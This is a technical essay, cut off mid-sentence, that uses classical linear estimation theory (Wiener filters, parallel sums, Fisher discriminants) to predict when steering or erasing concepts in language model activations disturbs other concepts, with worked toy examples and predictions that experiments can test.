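# What Classical Linear Estimation Theory Predicts About the Side Effects of Steering Language Models

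## Steering, erasure and the ways concepts can be close

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, leaving its weights and prompt unchanged. An engineer picks a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or writing in a cheerful tone, finds a direction in the space of internal numbers that goes with it, and pushes the numbers along that direction while the model generates text. The method takes little compute and often works, but it also has unintended effects. For example, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) lists among the method's weaknesses the finding that steering a model toward happiness makes it refuse fewer harmful requests.

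Linear estimation theory, which long predates language model steering, was developed to recover a wanted quantity from noisy measurements that correlate with one another. Its standard tools include the Wiener filter, the linear estimator with the least mean squared error; Tikhonov regularization, which keeps such an estimator stable when data are scarce; and shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward a fixed target to lower its total expected error. Correlation causes the same difficulty when an engineer wants to change a concept rather than estimate it, because the engineer must account for every other concept that correlates with it. Since most steering edits are linear, the theory's standard results apply directly to the question of when an edit must disturb a second concept and by how much.

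### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how the model processes them. The model converts each token to an identifying number ("cat" might be 1777) and uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a list of values. Each layer in turn then revises the list, using information from the other tokens. The model uses the list from the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token and repeats the process.

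An activation, written h, is this list at one layer for one token. Its length d is large. For example, d is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) use in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define h as a running total of the token's embedding and the output of every block of computation up to that layer. If an engineer adds a vector to the total at one layer, it therefore stays there in later layers unless a later block cancels it.

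An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. In Braun's illustration one direction stands for gender and another for royalty, so that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". The general claim goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

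h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

where ρ₁(x) measures how far text x has the first property and w₁ is the direction belonging to that property. Braun separates a weak version, on which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version on which nearly all are, and judges the strong one almost certainly false for models of the current type. Days of the week, for instance, can lie on a circle. Linear theory needs only the weak version, but it needs it for the particular concepts at stake.

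### The mean difference

To find a concept's direction, researchers compare texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. An early recipe took two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one activation from the other. Averaging over many pairs gives a more robust vector, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, note. A typical pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one letter showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. With N pairs the steering vector is

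v = (1/N) × the sum over pairs of (h₊ − h₋)

which equals the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. This is the mean difference, the commonest steering vector.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) states a least-squares justification for the mean difference as a theorem. Suppose we want one constant shift u to bring the negative examples as close as possible to their positive partners, and let D = h₊ − h₋ be the shift a given pair would need. The average of ‖D − u‖² equals the spread of D around its mean, which does not depend on u, plus the squared distance between that mean and u. The best u is therefore the mean of D. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the same vector from a different criterion. If an edit must make the average of the negative examples match the positive average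 while changing the negative examples as little as possible, then translating them by the mean difference is a solution. Both results measure change by ordinary distance in activation space. Neither criterion includes a term for any other concept, so neither gives a reason to expect the mean difference to have little effect on the rest of the model's behaviour.

As a toy example with d = 2, suppose four negative reviews have activations (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and four positive reviews have (4, 2), (4, 3), (6, 3) and (6, 4). The averages are (1, 1) and (5, 3), so v = (4, 2).

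The variance of a coordinate is its average squared difference from its mean. For these eight points, it is 5 for the first coordinate and 1.5 for the second. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their differences from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. Here it is 2.5. The covariance matrix Σ contains these numbers, with rows (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5). For any direction u of length one, uᵀΣu is the variance of the activations along u.

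A linear probe is a model fitted to predict a concept from activations. It multiplies each entry of h by a weight and adds the results to get a score, rᵀh. Fitting by least squares to the eight reviews gives weights proportional to (1, 0), so we can use the first coordinate as the sentiment score. It is 2 or less for every negative review and 4 or more for every positive one. Formality is a second concept, and its score is the second coordinate.

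A readout vector r turns an activation into a score, while an activation pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept varies. For sentiment, the readout vector here is (1, 0) and the pattern is (4, 2). Multiplying r by Σ gives a vector that points along the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker take this relation from earlier work on brain imaging, and Wiener filtering explains it.

### Three linear edits

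Most steering methods apply one of three formulas. The table works each of them out for the negative review at h = (2, 2).

| Edit | Formula | Setting | Result | Sentiment score | Formality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αv | α = 0.5 | (4, 3) | 2 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Projection | h − (vᵀh / vᵀv)v | v = (4, 2) | (−0.4, 0.8) | 2 → −0.4 | 2 → 0.8 |
| Affine map | Ah + b | A halves the first coordinate; b = (2.5, 0) | (3.5, 2) | 2 → 3.5 | 2 → 2 |

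Addition is the most popular edit. It adds αv to the activation, where the steering strength α sets how far the activation moves. This changes the score of a concept with readout vector r by α rᵀv, the same amount for every text. With α = 1, the edit would move the average activation for negative reviews exactly onto the average for positive ones. Formality rises along with sentiment because the positive reviews in the sample happened to be more formal, which gives v a nonzero second coordinate.

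Projection removes whatever part of the activation lies along v. For h = (2, 2), vᵀh is 12 and vᵀv is 20, so the edit subtracts 0.6v. Applied to all eight reviews it sends both class averages to (−0.2, 0.4). Once the averages coincide, no linear probe can do better than chance at telling the classes apart, which is the definition of concept erasure. The cost to formality is heavy: scores that ran from 0 to 4 now take only the values 0 and 0.8. Which direction one projects out matters a great deal. Removing the readout vector (1, 0) instead would leave the averages at (0, 1) and (0, 3), and a new probe could recover sentiment from the second coordinate. (Closed-form erasure methods look for the edit that equalizes the averages with the least total change to the activations.)

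Erasing a concept has a different aim from steering toward its opposite. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model whose activations no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text. It might write toxic text more often, because it has lost the information it needs to avoid doing so. Someone who wants harmless text usually wants the activations on the harmless side, with the distinction intact.

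The affine map includes the other two edits as special cases. Setting A to the identity matrix and b to αv gives addition, and setting A to I − vvᵀ/(vᵀv) and b to zero gives projection. In general, the map can push different texts by different amounts. The one in the table moves the first coordinate halfway to 5, the positive average, so it raises a review at 0 by 2.5 and lowers one at 6 by 0.5. Singh and colleagues use an affine map to match the covariances of the two classes as well as their averages.

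### How two concepts can be near

People who work on steering often say that two concepts are close, or entangled, and they can mean at least three things by it.

One way two concepts can be close is that their readout vectors overlap, so that r₁ᵀr₂ is not zero. Adding α r₁ to an activation then changes the second concept's score by α r₁ᵀr₂. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some overlap is inevitable if a model represents more than d concepts. Interpretability research suggests that language models represent many more, which is called superposition. Braun adds that some concepts may themselves be entangled, such as sentiment and toxicity, because toxic text is usually negative in tone.

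Concepts can also be close because they occur together in text. In the toy case, sentiment and formality scores correlate at about 0.91 across the eight reviews, and a mean difference computed from those reviews picks up both concepts. The overlap test does not detect this relationship because their readout vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. Wehner and colleagues count such spurious correlation as a basic obstacle to isolating any concept from examples.

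When concepts occur together in text, training can make their directions in a model overlap. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Words that appeared together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with directions that pointed partly the same way. This overlap helps the network reconstruct the records, because the presence of one word is evidence for the other. The effect was strongest when the compression was tight or when training penalized large weights. These were toy networks with known inputs, so the results establish a mechanism but not how much of the overlap in a large model it explains.

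Finally, two concepts can be close because the model uses one to compute the other in later layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas units' activity with that of California units made it answer "Sacramento". An edit can therefore change a concept a few layers later even if it leaves that concept's score unchanged at the edited layer.

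Linear estimation theory handles overlap and co-occurrence directly, through inner products and covariances. It can predict effects on downstream computation only to the extent that a matrix can approximate the layers in between. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about fifty behaviours in each of three open models and scored the effect on 67. The similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in how strongly one affected the other. They got better forecasts by approximating the layers in between with a linear map, fitted from the edited layer to a later one. They sent the steering vector through this map and applied the affected behaviour's readout vector at the later layer. Among the largest effects it forecast, this method got the direction of change right in 68–78% of cases, compared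 with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

One problem with using similarity to predict side effects is that similarity is symmetric and side effects need not be. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. A single similarity score for the pair cannot predict both signs, but a linear forecast can if it represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector and the affected behaviour by its readout vector.

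### Two kinds of side effect

An off-target effect is a change in a behaviour other than the steered one. In an example from Wehner and colleagues, a model made more aware of gender bias then shows more age bias. Capability degradation is a loss of accuracy, coherence or relevance on tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour. Ostermann and colleagues combine the two in their criterion of "specificity", which an adaptation method meets when it neither changes other behaviours nor reduces general ability. This is reasonable for a practitioner choosing a method, but the distinction matters for theory. An off-target effect corresponds to movement along a particular readout vector, and inner products give its size. Capability loss probably has more to do with pushing activations outside the range they occupy on ordinary text, which depends on the length of the push and how much activations normally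 vary in that direction.

Experiments also have to separate side effects on particular behaviours from a general breakdown of the text, since a model that produces gibberish will score differently on almost any behaviour. For each steering vector, Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of strengths that left the text coherent, then measured side effects only within that range.

In the toy case, adding 0.5v raised sentiment by 2 and formality by 1. Adding (2, 0) would have raised sentiment by the same amount and left formality alone, so the rise in formality came from the choice of vector. But if a third concept had a readout vector of (3, 0), any edit that changed the sentiment score would change that concept's score three times as much. Even adding (2, 0) could reduce capability, because the two coordinates nearly always rise together in this sample and this edit moves only the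 first. When steering a model has unintended side effects, which of them would follow from any edit that moves the target concept, and which come from a poor choice of edit?

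## What Wiener filtering predicts

When an engineer removes a concept from a model's activations, the Wiener filter recovers the rest of the activation with the lowest mean squared error any linear edit can achieve. That error is unavoidable with a linear edit, and any error above it comes from the choice of edit.

To apply Wiener filtering, we write an activation as h = s + n, where s is everything worth keeping and n is the contribution of the unwanted concept, such as toxicity. Speech engineers use the same equation with s as a voice and n as background noise. Their algebra works for activations only to the extent that activations are sums of two such parts.

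### Deriving the filter

Suppose s and n average zero, which we can arrange by subtracting the average activation, and are uncorrelated. We want a matrix G that makes Gh as close as possible to s, so we minimize the average of ‖s − Gh‖².

The orthogonality principle identifies the best G. It is the one whose error, e = s − Gh, is uncorrelated with every entry of h, or E[ehᵀ] = 0, where E means an average over text. If the error did correlate with some entry, we could use that entry to predict part of the error and subtract it. For a proof, compare G with any other matrix V. The error of V is e + (G − V)h, and its average squared length is

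E‖e‖² + E‖(G − V)h‖² + 2E[eᵀ(G − V)h]

The last term contains only products of an entry of e and an entry of h, and these products average to zero. The middle term cannot be negative, so V cannot do better than G.

Writing out the condition gives E[shᵀ] = G E[hhᵀ]. Since s and n are uncorrelated, E[shᵀ] is the covariance matrix Σₛ of the wanted part, and E[hhᵀ] is Σₛ + Σₙ. Therefore

G = Σₛ(Σₛ + Σₙ)⁻¹

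*Direction-Preserving MIMO Speech Enhancement Using a Neural Covariance Estimator* (Deppisch, 2026) applies this filter to recordings from several microphones. It also writes the filter as I − Σₙ(Σₛ + Σₙ)⁻¹, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the recording.

With a single coordinate, G is just a number g, the signal variance divided by the total variance. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, call it the Wiener gain. If the wanted part has variance 4 and the unwanted part variance 1, then g = 4/5 = 0.8. The error is (1 − g)s − gn, and its two pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

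- distortion of the signal: 0.2² × 4 = 0.16
- remaining noise: 0.8² × 1 = 0.64

The total error is 0.8. Leaving the activation alone would give an error of 1, all of it noise. Projection, which sets the coordinate to zero, would give an error of 4, all of it distortion. When wanted content accounts for most of the variance along a direction, deleting that direction produces a much larger error than leaving the activation alone.

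In many dimensions, we can choose coordinates in which both covariance matrices are diagonal, though the axes need not be perpendicular. The filter then applies a separate gain to each coordinate. The gain is near one where the wanted part varies much more than the unwanted part, and near zero where it varies much less. Projection allows only gains of zero and one.

The filter shrinks the unwanted concept's contribution to later layers, whose weights stay fixed, but it generally does not erase the concept. If every gain is above zero, G has an inverse, so a new probe fitted to the filtered activations can detect the concept as well as before. Erasing the concept would give a larger total error than the filter does.

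The formula also changes when s and n are correlated, as sentiment and formality were in the toy reviews. The orthogonality principle still holds, but E[shᵀ] and E[hhᵀ] now include the covariance between s and n. If that covariance is 1 in the scalar example, the best gain is (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 2), or about 0.71, and the error falls to 0.43. Keeping the gain at 0.8, which wrongly assumes no correlation, gives an error of 0.48. Both errors are lower than before because the distortion of s now partly offsets the remaining noise. This improves the estimate of s, but it also means the squared error can be small even when much of the unwanted concept remains.

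### When removal costs nothing

By the orthogonality principle, the covariance matrix of the error is Σₛ − GΣₛ, or

Σₛ − Σₛ(Σₛ + Σₙ)⁻¹Σₛ

Mathematicians call this expression the parallel sum of Σₛ and Σₙ, written Σₛ:Σₙ. W. N. Anderson and R. J. Duffin introduced the operation in 1969 for electrical networks. Resistors of 4 ohms and 1 ohm in parallel have a combined resistance of 0.8 ohms, the same number as the total error in the scalar example. *Perturbation estimation for the parallel sum of Hermitian positive semi-definite matrices* (Luo, Song and Xu, 2018) gives the general definition A(A + B)†B, where † denotes a generalized inverse that exists even when A + B is not invertible.

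The range of a covariance matrix is the set of directions in which its signal varies. Anderson and Duffin proved that the range of a parallel sum is the intersection of the two ranges. *On Parallel Sum and Difference of Matrices* (Mitra and Puri, 1973) lists this property among the known results for a wider class of matrices. The filter turns s into Gs, so it removes (I − G)s. Multiplying I − G by Σₛ gives the parallel sum Σₛ:Σₙ, so the filter leaves s intact only if the two ranges share only the zero vector. The product GΣₙ also equals Σₛ:Σₙ, so under the same condition the filter removes n completely. If the ranges share any direction, the filter must both distort s and leave some of n behind.

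The condition does not require the two parts to be perpendicular. Suppose s varies only along (1, 0), with variance 4, while n varies only along (1, 1), 45 degrees away, with a covariance matrix whose entries are all 1. The filter has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), so it leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (1, 1) to zero. Orthogonal projection to remove (1, 1) would also eliminate n, but it would turn (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), halving the wanted coordinate. The overlap between the directions does not by itself cause this loss, since the filter avoids it.

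As the angle shrinks, a filter that separates s and n perfectly becomes more sensitive to disturbances that belong to neither. At 10 degrees, the filter's first row would be roughly (1, −5.7), so such a disturbance of 0.1 in the second coordinate would shift the estimate of s by 0.57.

When the ranges do overlap, the size of the error depends on how much each part varies in the shared directions. Luo and colleagues cite a simple case from Anderson and Duffin in which both covariance matrices are projections, so each part has variance one in every direction of its own subspace and none elsewhere. The parallel sum is then half the projection onto the shared directions, so the filter's error is half the original variance in those directions and zero everywhere else.

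Another of their results, a variational formula that Hansen (2021), in *A note on the parallel sum*, proves in a more intuitive way, gives the error for a particular readout vector. Suppose a later layer computes the score rᵀs. The least error with which any linear filter can preserve this score is the minimum, over all vectors u, of

uᵀΣₛu + (r − u)ᵀΣₙ(r − u)

Here r − u is the vector that estimates the score from the whole activation. The first term is distortion and the second is remaining noise. A score therefore survives removal well if its readout vector is the sum of two vectors, one along which the wanted part hardly varies and one along which the unwanted concept hardly varies. The same edit can affect two behaviours very differently, even if both look equally close to the removed concept.

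The parallel sum also never decreases when either covariance grows, as Luo and colleagues note. Suppose an engineer removes profanity as well as toxicity, and the two contributions are uncorrelated with each other and with s. Then Σₙ grows, and the smallest achievable error stays the same or rises.

In real activations, an unwanted concept probably varies at least slightly in most directions, because texts express it in many ways. If so, some distortion is inevitable, though it may be small. A small sample can hide this distortion. If we estimate Σₛ and Σₙ from 500 texts each in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the estimated ranges have at most 500 dimensions each and will almost never intersect except at zero. The filter will then appear to separate the two parts perfectly on those texts, whatever the true covariances are.

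### Trading removal against distortion

Minimum squared error counts a unit of distortion as no worse than a unit of remaining noise. Speech engineers often want a different balance. *Rank-1 Constrained Multichannel Wiener Filter for Speech Recognition in Noisy Environments* (2017) describes a filter that minimizes the distortion plus μ times the remaining noise, where μ is a number the engineer chooses. The solution is

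Σₛ(Σₛ + μΣₙ)⁻¹

In the scalar example, the gain becomes 4/(4 + μ):

| μ | Gain | Distortion | Remaining noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 2.56 | 0.04 | 2.6 |

The first increases in μ above zero remove noise with little distortion. Going from μ = 0 to μ = 1 removes 0.36 of noise and adds 0.16 of distortion, while going from 4 to 16 removes only 0.21 more noise and adds 1.56 of distortion. When steering a language model, partly reducing an unwanted concept should therefore do much less damage than removing nearly all of it.

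With several coordinates, μ close to zero can still be useful. *Controlling the Parameterized Multi-channel Wiener Filter using a tiny neural network* (2025) notes that many engineers set μ to 0 or 1. Setting it to 1 gives the ordinary Wiener filter, and setting it to 0 gives the minimum variance distortionless response filter, which removes as much noise as possible without distorting the voice. This works because a voice from a single source reaches the microphones in fixed proportions, so the filter has to protect only one direction. The counterpart in a language model would be to protect a single concept with a known activation pattern and suppress whatever else the engineer counts as noise.

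Changing μ only exchanges one error for the other, but a better covariance estimate can reduce both. Deppisch simulated a six-microphone array in rooms with one speaker and up to three noise sources, and trained two neural networks to estimate the noise covariance for a Wiener-type filter. One network gave 11.7 decibels of noise reduction and a signal-to-distortion ratio of 9.4 decibels. The other removed slightly more noise (12.1 decibels) but had a worse ratio (8.5). With a noise covariance computed from the noise alone, the same kind of filter did better on both measures, at 15.6 and 11.0 decibels. If removing a concept from a language model damages its other abilities, the cause may therefore be a poor covariance estimate, overlap between concepts, or both.

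Researchers have applied Wiener filtering to a vision-language model. Most steering, however, adds a vector to the activations instead of filtering them, so it requires choosing which vector to add.

### Why the best detector is not the pattern

A linear probe's readout vector r gives the most accurate score for a concept, but this does not imply that adding r to the activations is the right way to steer. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) make a similar point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A large weight on a measurement channel does not imply that the channel carries the signal. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

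In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and a second channel records the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best readout vector is (1, −1). The second channel contains none of the brain signal, but its negative weight cancels the heartbeat in the first.

Adding (1, −1) to the recordings makes them look as if the signal had risen by 2 and the heartbeat had fallen by 1. Adding (2, 0) raises the signal by the same amount and leaves the heartbeat alone. In steering terms, adding the readout vector (1, −1) has an off-target effect on the heartbeat that adding (2, 0) avoids.

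The vector (2, 0) points along the signal's activation pattern. To find the pattern for any readout vector, we can use the orthogonality principle in the opposite direction and predict the activation from the score z = rᵀh. The best prediction has the form az for some vector a, and its error must be uncorrelated with z. This gives E[hz] = aE[z²], and since E[hz] = Σr,

a = Σr / (rᵀΣr)

Haufe and colleagues prove a general version that covers several scores at once. The pattern and the readout vector point in the same direction only in special cases, such as when the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

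If a second concept has readout vector q, adding a multiple of Σr changes that concept's score in proportion to qᵀΣr, the covariance between the two concepts' scores. A push along the pattern therefore leaves uncorrelated scores unchanged and moves correlated ones the way they usually vary with the first score. This is an advantage in the heartbeat example, where the two quantities are independent, but a disadvantage in the toy reviews, where a push along the pattern (4, 2) makes a review more formal and a push along the readout vector (1, 0) does not.

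For two classes of text, the standard optimal readout is the Fisher discriminant, r = C⁻¹v, where v is the mean difference and C is the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary among texts of the same class. The discriminant maximizes the variance of the score between classes relative to its variance within them. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, no other score separates the classes better. Haufe and colleagues construct a two-channel case in which the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between classes. Because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, the discriminant also gives weight to the second channel, which contains no class information. It is proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice as much weight as the first. The discriminant's score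 has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

The discriminant's pattern is the mean difference. To see why, let p be the share of texts that have the concept. The full covariance matrix is the within-class part plus the part due to the difference between averages, Σ = C + p(1 − p)vvᵀ. Multiplying it by C⁻¹v gives

Σr = v + p(1 − p)(vᵀC⁻¹v)v

which is a multiple of v, as Sadeghi and Becker point out in applying the result to language models. In the toy reviews, C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so C⁻¹v is (4, 0), along the sentiment readout. Multiplying that by Σ gives (20, 10), which is five times v.

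The best detector is therefore not necessarily the right vector to add. The mean difference may not be right either, because the pattern only describes how activations vary in a sample of text. To choose between them, we need an account of what makes a push harmful.

### The cheapest push

Suppose an engineer wants to raise a score rᵀh by a fixed amount c, and the harm done by a push δ is the quadratic cost δᵀMδ for some matrix M. At the cheapest push, no small change to δ that keeps rᵀδ fixed can lower the cost. The gradient of the cost, 2Mδ, must therefore be a multiple of r, and

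δ = c M⁻¹r / (rᵀM⁻¹r)

The push with the smallest penalty is proportional to M⁻¹r, and its penalty is c²/(rᵀM⁻¹r). The derivation is standard, but both results depend on M, and there are several reasonable choices for it.

The simplest choice of M is the identity matrix I, which measures harm by the ordinary length of the push. The best push is then the readout vector.

If M = Σ⁻¹, pushes in high-variance directions incur a small penalty. The reasoning is that activations often move far in those directions on ordinary text, so the later layers have learned to handle such values. If activations are normally distributed, the penalty measures how improbable the average activation becomes after the push. The best push is Σr, the activation pattern, which is the mean difference when r is the Fisher discriminant.

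Setting M = Σ penalizes pushes along high-variance directions most heavily. The reasoning is that a direction may have high variance because many features contribute to it, so a push along it disturbs all of them. The best push is then Σ⁻¹r, which favours directions where activations normally vary little.

The table applies each cost to the toy reviews, for a push that raises the sentiment score by 2.

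| Assumed cost M | Cheapest push | Change in formality | Cost if M = I | Cost if M = Σ⁻¹ | Cost if M = Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4.8 | 20 |
| Σ⁻¹ | (2, 1) | +1 | 5 | 0.8 | 31.5 |
| Σ | (2, −3.3) | −3.3 | 15.1 | 75.9 | 3.3 |

The two covariance-based penalties push formality in opposite directions. With M = Σ⁻¹, formality should rise along with sentiment because the two normally rise together. The push that minimizes the penalty for M = Σ instead lowers formality sharply, to avoid the direction in which the reviews vary most. Each push does very badly under the other penalty. For example, the best push for M = Σ incurs about 95 times the minimum penalty if the true penalty uses M = Σ⁻¹.

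Which cost is more realistic depends in part on how later layers read features. Suppose an activation is a sum of many uncorrelated features, each with variance one, and that feature i has pattern aᵢ. Then Σ is the sum of all the products aᵢaᵢᵀ. Let the harm of a push be the total squared change in the features' scores. If feature i has readout vector rᵢ, then M is the sum of all the products rᵢrᵢᵀ. There are two natural cases:

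- If later layers read each feature along its own pattern, so that rᵢ = aᵢ, then M = Σ.
- If they read each feature with its Wiener filter, so that rᵢ = Σ⁻¹aᵢ, then M = Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹.

Which of the two candidates for M is more accurate depends on whether later layers correct for correlations between activation entries when they read a feature. Training rewards accurate readouts, which is some reason to expect Σ⁻¹ to be closer to the true M. However, this argument is based on an idealized model, not on measurements of a real one, and the true M may be neither candidate.

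A more direct measure of harm is how much a push changes the model's output. To measure side effects, Sadeghi and Becker took 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small pushes, this divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, so it too is approximately a quadratic penalty. Its matrix is half the average Fisher information matrix F, which describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each change in the activation. The push that does the least harm for a given effect is then proportional to F⁻¹r.

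This output-based measure needs no assumption about how variance relates to harm, and it allows fairer comparisons between models than vector length does. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, adding a vector one-tenth as long as the activation changed the output of Gemma-3-12B roughly 100 times as much as it changed the outputs of the other two models. But Sadeghi and Becker caution that equal changes on neutral text may not mean equal disruption on particular tasks. Steering that damages only arithmetic, for example, could barely change the outputs on Wikipedia sentences. The measure also counts the intended change as harm, since a model steered to be cheerful should predict somewhat different words even after a neutral sentence.

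### Predictions that experiments can test

Applied to language models, these results give at least four predictions.

1. The direction that best detects a concept should differ from the direction that best steers it. If the Fisher discriminant is the readout that matters and the cost is close to Σ⁻¹, then the mean difference should steer best at a fixed cost. With M = I, the discriminant itself should win, and with M = Σ the best push should lie even further from the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions that runs from a regularized discriminant to the mean difference. A win for the mean difference would not settle the choice of M, however, because the model might instead read the behaviour along the mean difference, in which case M = I would favour the same vector.

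2. A push along the activation pattern should move other concepts' scores in the direction in which they correlate with the target on ordinary text, and by amounts proportional to the covariances. A push along the readout vector should move them according to the overlap of the readout vectors instead. The two rules sometimes predict opposite signs, so an experiment that tried both pushes on the same pair of concepts could tell whether the linear theory holds.

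3. Small increases in steering strength should change the target score and any single off-target score in proportion to the strength, while the divergence in the model's output should grow with its square. Doubling a weak push should double its intended effect and quadruple the divergence. A sudden jump in either would mean that the push had left the range in which a linear approximation works.

4. The damage from removing a concept should depend on how much wanted variance lies in the directions it shares with other content. The angle between two concepts' directions should predict the damage poorly once the edit takes covariances into account, because a filter can separate directions that are far from perpendicular. With projection, which ignores covariances, the angle should matter much more.

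## When a linear edit must move a second concept

Adding a steering vector changes the score of every concept whose readout vector is not perpendicular to it. An engineer who knows those readout vectors can choose a steering vector that leaves some of the scores unchanged, but it has to be longer, and its length grows with the similarity between the concepts. However, any linear edit that erases a concept also destroys part of what a linear probe can learn about every correlated concept.

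### Holding one neighbour still

Suppose the target concept has readout vector r₁ and a neighbouring concept has readout vector r₂, both of length one. Let ρ = r₁ᵀr₂ be the cosine of the angle between them. The shortest edit that raises the target score by c is cr₁. It changes the neighbour's score by cρ, so at ρ = 0.9 the neighbour's score changes by 90% as much as the target's.

To hold the neighbour still, a push δ must satisfy r₁ᵀδ = c and r₂ᵀδ = 0. The shortest push that does so subtracts from r₁ the part that lies along r₂, then rescales what is left:

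δ = c(r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Any component perpendicular to both readout vectors would lengthen the push without changing either score. The protected push, which leaves the second score unchanged, has squared length c²/(1 − ρ²), compared with c² for the unprotected push.

For example, let r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.9, 0.44), which gives ρ = 0.9. The protected push for c = 1 is about (1, −2.06). It moves the activation about twice as far perpendicular to the target's readout vector as along it, because the neighbour's score depends only weakly on the perpendicular direction, so cancelling the rise in that score takes a large movement. The squared length of this push is 5.3 times that of the unprotected push. The factor would be 1.33 at ρ = 0.5 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99. Protection is impossible only if the two readout vectors are parallel.

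The extra length also affects concepts that the engineer did not think to protect. If a third concept's readout vector points in a random direction, the expected squared change in its score is proportional to the squared length of the push. Protecting one neighbour at ρ = 0.9 therefore makes the average squared side effect on unrelated concepts 5.3 times as large.

Partial protection is much cheaper. If the neighbour may move by mc, the squared length of the shortest push is

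c² × [1 + (ρ − m)² / (1 − ρ²)]

At ρ = 0.9 and c = 1, halving the neighbour's movement from 0.9c to 0.45c raises the edit's squared length from 1 to 2.1, and removing the other half raises it to 5.3. The first half of the reduction accounts for a quarter of the total increase in squared length.

The same formulas hold for any other quadratic penalty on the perturbation, with a different measure of similarity in place of ρ. If the penalty matrix is Σ⁻¹, that measure is the correlation between the two scores. In the toy reviews, sentiment and formality have a squared correlation of 5/6, so holding formality still multiplies the minimum penalty by 6, from 0.8 for the push (2, 1) to 4.8 for the push (2, 0).

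### Protecting many concepts

With several protected concepts, we subtract from the target's readout vector r its best approximation r̂ by a weighted sum of the protected readout vectors. Let R² be the squared length of r̂, which is the share of r that the protected readouts can reproduce. Then

δ = c(r − r̂) / (1 − R²)

and the squared length of the push is c²/(1 − R²). A push that protects all of them exists unless R² = 1, meaning that the target's readout vector lies in the span of the protected ones.

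In regression, 1/(1 − R²) is called the variance inflation factor. When predictors are correlated, the data determine one predictor's coefficient only through the part of that predictor that the others cannot reproduce. If that part is small, the coefficient has a large variance. A protected push is limited in the same way, because it can act only through the part of the target's readout that no protected concept shares.

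Many weak overlaps can add up to a strong one. If the protected readout vectors are perpendicular to one another, R² is the sum of their squared cosines with the target. Protecting 81 such concepts, each with a cosine of only 0.1, gives R² = 0.81, the same as protecting one concept with a cosine of 0.9. In a table of pairwise similarities, the target with 81 weak overlaps would look nearly independent of every other concept.

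Protecting even unrelated concepts requires a larger edit, though the increase is small for a few dozen of them. If k protected readout vectors point in random directions in d dimensions, their span contains on average a fraction k/d of the target readout vector's squared length. In a model with d = 4,096, protecting 41 random concepts increases the edit's squared length by about 1%, and protecting 2,048 doubles it. With 4,096 protected concepts, no edit can move the target without also moving at least one of them.

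The conflict remains when an edit penalizes movement in the protected concepts instead of forbidding it. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that a least-squares edit of an image generator's weights must disturb a protected concept at least in proportion to a measure of its similarity to the target.

### How LEACE erases a concept

A push moves every activation by the same amount, so a new probe can still detect every concept as well as before. Erasure has to make one concept undetectable. In the toy reviews, projection did this by making the class averages equal. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss function if and only if the class averages are equal. The averages are equal exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance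 with the concept's label.

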